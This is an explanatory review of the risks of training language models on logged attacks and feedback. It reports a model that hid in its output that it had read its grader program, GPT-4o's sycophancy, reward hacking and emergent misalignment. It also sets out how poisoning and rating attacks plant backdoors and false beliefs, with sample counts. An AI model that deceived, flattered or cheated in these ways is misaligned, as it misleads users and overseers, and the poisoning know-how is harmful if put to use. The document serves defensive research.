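Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not protect it from the effects of training. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (CoT is chain of thought, the written reasoning) describes a model that could read the program used to check its answers. The researchers penalized the model for mentioning this in its final output, and it then mentioned it less in its reasoning as well, although they didn't penalize the reasoning directly. In most transcripts, the model claimed in its output that it couldn't see the program, even though it had read it in the same turn. The penalty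 also lowered the share of tasks the model passed by 11 percentage points.

Google's comparison run showed no such spillover, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Part of the reason may be that the penalty on outputs targeted an admission of reading the program, not the act itself. A developer could make the same mistake by penalizing an assistant for saying "phishing".

Developers can also expose a model's reasoning to the training signal by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least Anthropic's second such incident. The 8% figure doesn't measure how much the model's reasoning changed as a result, but the incident shows that a policy against training on reasoning needs software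 that enforces it.

### Why developers train on caught failures anyway

Keeping a test clean is a poor reason to leave a known fault in a product. If the phishing role-play works, other people will find it, and a developer that had the record but didn't train on it will struggle to explain that to the victims.

Some failures also appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use, which the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole tasks before it restored limited access. Ignoring the failures would have left both the model and the tests worse. But because the same failures informed both the training and the new tests, a good score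 on those tests is much stronger evidence of better behavior if OpenAI kept the individual cases used in training out of the tests.

Direct training makes most sense for a narrow fault such as one jailbreak, as Kutasov and colleagues argue, but the developer can still hold some cases out. Suppose the log contains 40 prompts from a new attack family, and 30 go into training. If the model still fails on 30% of such prompts, there is a 97% chance that it will fail on at least one of the remaining ten. If it still fails on 5%, the chance is only 40%, so passing all ten would not rule out a failure rate that low.

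### Which precautions have evidence behind them

The evidence most clearly supports using fresh tests. In *CHASE*, protection appeared complete when tested only on stored PAIR attacks, but not when PAIR could revise its prompts.

A fresh test has to be large and varied. If a model passes n independent prompts without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the model's true failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 prompts. But prompts from one attack family tend to succeed or fail together. If the 300 prompts come from 30 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, they provide about as much information as 55 independent prompts (300/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 5.5%. Adding new families lowers this limit much more than adding paraphrases of existing prompts.

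Good evidence also supports testing on held-out attack families, which have repeatedly revealed weaknesses that tests closer to the training data missed. The gap between results on A3's own final test and an outside one suggests that held-out families work less well when the same generator writes both the training prompts and the test.

The case for using a different judge in evaluation is somewhat weaker. The *MART* results suggest that the judge used in training can be too lenient, but a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two classifiers trained on the same labels may both miss a phishing email written by a fictional character. Human reviewers should check a random sample of the answers that both judges accept, because a sample of disagreements would leave out errors that both make.

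Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with real use and found a gap in all six models they studied. OpenAI has begun to track this gap. It also monitors models during training and internal use and runs auditing agents that look for misbehavior, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Comparing tests with real use requires access to real conversations, which business customers' contracts often rule out.

No experiment here measures the benefit of recording which cases a developer has used, but the other precautions depend on this record. For the phishing prompt, it should list every paraphrase and translation, every model trained on the prompt or its variants, including reward models and filters, and every test that contains any of them. Otherwise, a team that builds a test two years later can't know that the prompt is already in the training data.

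The last precaution is to keep some detectors out of training entirely. Google's comparison run and Baker and colleagues' work both support this for detectors that read a model's reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against probes of a model's internal activity could have the same effect. They are using models' reasoning to check new detection methods while it is still readable.

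A detector that never supplies a reward can still become less useful through selection. If a developer retrains the model each time the detector raises an alarm and stops when the alarms stop, the developer has used the detector to help choose the final model, just as the 100-prompt test was used with the 30 training runs. This selection pressure is weaker than the pressure from a reward on every answer, but it grows with each attempt. The developer should therefore find the cause of each alarm before retraining and reserve at least one detector for the final check.

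## Poisoned logs, misleading feedback and harmful answers left in the data

Some people whose prompts a developer logs want to change the next model. A scammer who wants phishing emails could send prompts and ratings in the hope that the developer will train on them. Bad records can also arise without malice, as when honest users reward answers that flatter them or a developer loses the label that marked a phishing email as a violation.

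### Poisoned records

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to change how a model behaves. The attacker often wants a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Ordinary tests don't reveal it because they don't contain the trigger.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied this threat to RLHF. They imagined a dishonest worker among the people who write harmful prompts and choose the less harmful of two answers. The worker adds a trigger word to the prompts and deliberately chooses the more harmful answer. The researchers simulated this by altering part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters then gave the harmless answer the higher score:

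| Comparisons altered | Prompts without the trigger | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A developer who tested the reward model only on ordinary prompts would see nothing wrong, because the middle column barely changes.

The assistant was harder to corrupt than the reward model. The backdoor carried over to the assistant only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100). Poisoning 3% was enough if the attacker targeted a single topic or reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice. The experiment assumed that the developer used the same prompts for both stages of training and never checked the labels.

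Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, mainly studied pre-training. For this project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They tried to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

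Attack logs are usually added after pre-training, so the paper's smaller fine-tuning experiments are more relevant here. In those experiments, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A growing log therefore doesn't necessarily dilute an attack. However, further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the pre-training backdoors, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training.

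Rando and Tramèr had argued instead that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees, because two passes over data with 3% poison had a weaker effect than one pass over data with 5%. But a second pass only repeats the same examples. Souly and colleagues ran a better test by varying the amount of clean data directly, although they didn't test reinforcement learning.

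In all these attacks, the attacker controls more than the prompt. If a developer takes only the prompt from a log and writes a new answer, as in the supervised fine-tuning described earlier, any hidden trigger is paired with a safe answer, and the model learns nothing harmful from it. The danger is greatest when one person supplies both the prompt and the judgement. Rando and Tramèr suggest having different people write the prompts and rate the answers, but they didn't test this.

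### False claims planted through ratings

Users of a chatbot with feedback buttons supply both the prompts and the ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could plant a false claim using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, a tenth of them from the attacker. Before training, the model preferred false statements about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, this rose to 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack.

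The researchers also planted fake financial news. With 10,000 ordinary ratings in the training data, adding 1,000 from the attacker raised the model's preference for the false story from 32% to 73%. With only 2,000 ordinary ratings, the preference reached 85%. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

A 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the attack also works with DPO, so it doesn't depend on one training method. It is less clear how well the attack would work on a commercial product. In each of the results above, the attacker supplied at least 9% of the ratings, a share that would be harder to reach on a product that might collect millions. The ordinary ratings also dealt with other subjects, so nothing in the data contradicted the false claims. Hilel and colleagues note that companies may already filter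 out ratings like the attacker's.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can mislead a developer even if nobody is trying to. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers went too far to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

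The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had found such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

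Suppose, for example, that a user describes a reckless plan to quit their job. The main reward gives a frank answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while the reward from user ratings gives the frank answer 1 point and the flattering one 3. If the ratings have a weight of 0.25, the frank answer wins 2.25 to 1.75. Raising the weight to 1 makes the flattering answer win 4 to 3.

OpenAI found no serious problem in its standard evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. The company released the model because of the positive results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

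The trial with users was also a weak check because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward used. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good for people.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavior problems could now block a release even when other metrics were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

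OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The episode is therefore good evidence that the release process failed, but weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, while a trained reviewer's verdict records whether the answer broke a written rule. When the prompt is an attack, the two will often conflict. A user who asked for a phishing email and got one would probably give the answer a thumbs-up, and a developer who treated that as approval would reward the model for writing more phishing emails.

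*Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* reports that training on feedback from users, rather than annotators, led models to manipulate and deceive the users who were most vulnerable to it. The paper considers letting outside annotators veto users' ratings, which would at least stop a user's thumbs-up from outweighing a reviewer's "violation" verdict.

### How a harmful answer becomes an example to copy

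The phishing email is safe to keep in the log only while its verdict stays attached. If a developer exports the conversations for fine-tuning without the verdicts, the email looks like any other answer, and supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write it. The same thing happens if someone merges two logs, one where a high score means safe and one where it means harmful, and keeps the records that appear safest.

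Some harmful answers remain in the data even without such an accident, because checks and reviewers miss them. In the earlier example of 100,000 records, 0.4% of the records labeled safe were violations. Whether such a small share matters depends on what a model learns from it.

*Countdown-Code* suggests that a small share of bad examples in the training data can have a large effect. The paper studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by tampering with a test instead of solving the problem. When 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed such cheating, models learned to cheat, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the behavior. A developer who saw little cheating after fine-tuning could therefore still find a lot of it after reinforcement learning.

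### Emergent misalignment

A model can also learn something much broader than the examples show. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. In response to a prompt from a user who needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting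 money.

Training on wrong answers in every field led to broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so cleaning data by looking for shocking examples can miss the more harmful answers.

The researchers also compared the model's internal activity before and after training. The clearest change was in a pattern they call the "toxic persona", which is most active on text by morally dubious characters. They argue that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training. Becoming more like a malicious character is one way to make bad advice more likely, but it also makes the model behave badly in other situations.

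Wang and colleagues then varied the share of bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. At 5%, the tests found no misalignment, but the toxic persona was noticeably more active. An attack log in which 0.4% of the records labeled safe are violations is far below these levels. But if the log's score is reversed, nearly all the answers selected as safe could be harmful.

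The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. A reward model trained on reversed verdicts might have a similar effect.

Two later results suggest that attack logs are risky training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on prompts and answers generated from human-written web documents about villains and domination reliably caused emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not. Attack logs also consist of prompts and answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a fixed amount of bad data did more harm when it covered more fields. Attack logs usually cover many fields.

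However, the user asked for the phishing email, whereas the person with the car problem trusted the model and got harmful advice. Betley and colleagues found that most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the user requested the insecure code for a security course. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. It misbehaved in a few narrow areas but was not broadly misaligned. Training on the phishing email would therefore most likely teach a model to comply with similar requests. It could also change the model's character more widely, but that is less certain.

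Further training can repair much of the damage. About 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Some of the bad behavior remained on a broader set of tests. These experiments also began with a brief, artificial round of fine-tuning, so they don't show that a model is as easy to repair after a long training process.

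### Explaining bad behavior in the training prompt

The security-course result suggests that a model may not learn to behave badly in general if the prompt gives a reason for the bad answer. Inoculation prompting uses this as a remedy by adding an instruction to the training prompts to produce the unwanted behavior, then removing the instruction after training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. With all three, the trained models showed much less broad misalignment but still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code.

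They think the instruction works by making the bad answer more probable before training starts. This lowers the initial loss, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea on reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The best instructions were usually those that already drew out the unwanted behavior before training, so developers can compare instructions without training a model on each one. But the method can be sensitive to wording. In the sycophancy experiment, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when "behave" was changed to "respond".

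The evidence on reinforcement learning is more mixed. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on its programming tasks became broadly misaligned, and that inoculation prompting prevented this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Their misalignment score, an average of ten measures, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without inoculation prompting. Models trained with it scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

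Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem by first training the model on about 56,000 generated documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it scored 0.37 to 0.55, worse than without the documents. A model's stated opinion of a behavior is therefore a poor guide to how learning that behavior will change it. They add that a larger or better set of documents might work.

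Other teams have found less misalignment for inoculation prompting to prevent. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce Anthropic's result, in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. In a discussion of the post, Golechha and colleagues agreed that their low misalignment rates and wide margins of error make it hard to judge the method. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real programming tasks made a model more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also describes cheating without severe misalignment.

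Even when inoculation prompting works, the model may retain the bad behavior. After training, Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with certain instructions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the same risk for several common remedies, which can limit misalignment to particular contexts without removing it.

A developer who knows that an answer is harmful should replace it. Inoculation prompting makes more sense for data that probably contains bad answers nobody can find. The method seems to do little harm. When Wichers and colleagues used it on clean data, they found no significant loss in performance on the tasks they trained for, although one model became worse at following instructions in general.

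The method may also help against poisoning. Tan and colleagues built a dataset in which the answer was insecure code whenever the prompt contained a trigger. They added an instruction saying that the assistant was malicious only when an unusual token appeared in the prompt. This made the backdoor much less effective, even though the instruction didn't name the actual trigger. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger at all helped much less, so the developer has to suspect a backdoor to get the full benefit.

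### Defenses

None of these studies directly tests tracing records to their sources or limiting how many records each account can supply, and the argument for both measures is mostly arithmetic.

To trace a record, the developer has to store who wrote the prompt, who gave the verdict and how both were processed before entering the training set. If an account later turns out to be malicious, the developer can remove its records and find out which models need retraining. Storing identities conflicts with privacy, though. Anthropic, for example, removes the link to the user's ID from the feedback it stores. An anonymous number for each contributor, like the one in the dataset of Ganguli and colleagues, would preserve most of the benefit.

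The limit on records per account should be a fixed number instead of a percentage. In a log of 100,000 records, a 1% limit would let one account supply 1,000, as many as the attacker used to plant fake financial news in the experiment by Hilel and colleagues. With a limit of five, an attacker who needs 250 records has to run 50 accounts, which is more work but still possible.

Poisoned examples are hard to filter out because an attack log is supposed to contain harmful prompts, as Rando and Tramèr point out. The developer has to look for suspicious verdicts, for example by comparing them with the scores of a reward model trained on trusted data. But Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model matched honest labels only about 73% of the time. If 0.5% of their 42,500 comparisons were poisoned, this check would flag about 155 poisoned labels and 11,400 honest ones.

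The same filter works much better on contributors than on single records. If one person submits 50 comparisons, the reward model's scores would contradict about 14 of the labels if the person was honest and about 36 if every label was reversed. With only five comparisons per person, the expected numbers are 1.4 and 3.6, which are much harder to tell apart. A strict limit on comparisons per account therefore makes attackers harder to recognize, unless the developer can link their accounts in some other way.

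Reviewing a random sample works best for catching accidental errors. If a merge has reversed the scores, a person who reads 20 examples from the finished training file will almost certainly notice. The sample has to come from that file, since the original log may still be correct. Planted records are harder to catch because the sample may miss them and the reviewer may not recognize them as poisoned. A sample of 1,000 has a 92% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned records in a log of 100,000, but only a 2.5% chance in a log of 10 million.

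Tests before release can catch broad changes like emergent misalignment, but probably not a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. Warning signs inside the model may reveal smaller amounts of bad data, since the toxic persona became more active before ordinary tests found anything. Developers should also test the finished model as well as each change. OpenAI had tested the changes in the GPT-4o update separately, and each had looked like an improvement, but the combined model went wrong. The previous version was still available, so OpenAI could replace the combined model within about a day of deciding to.
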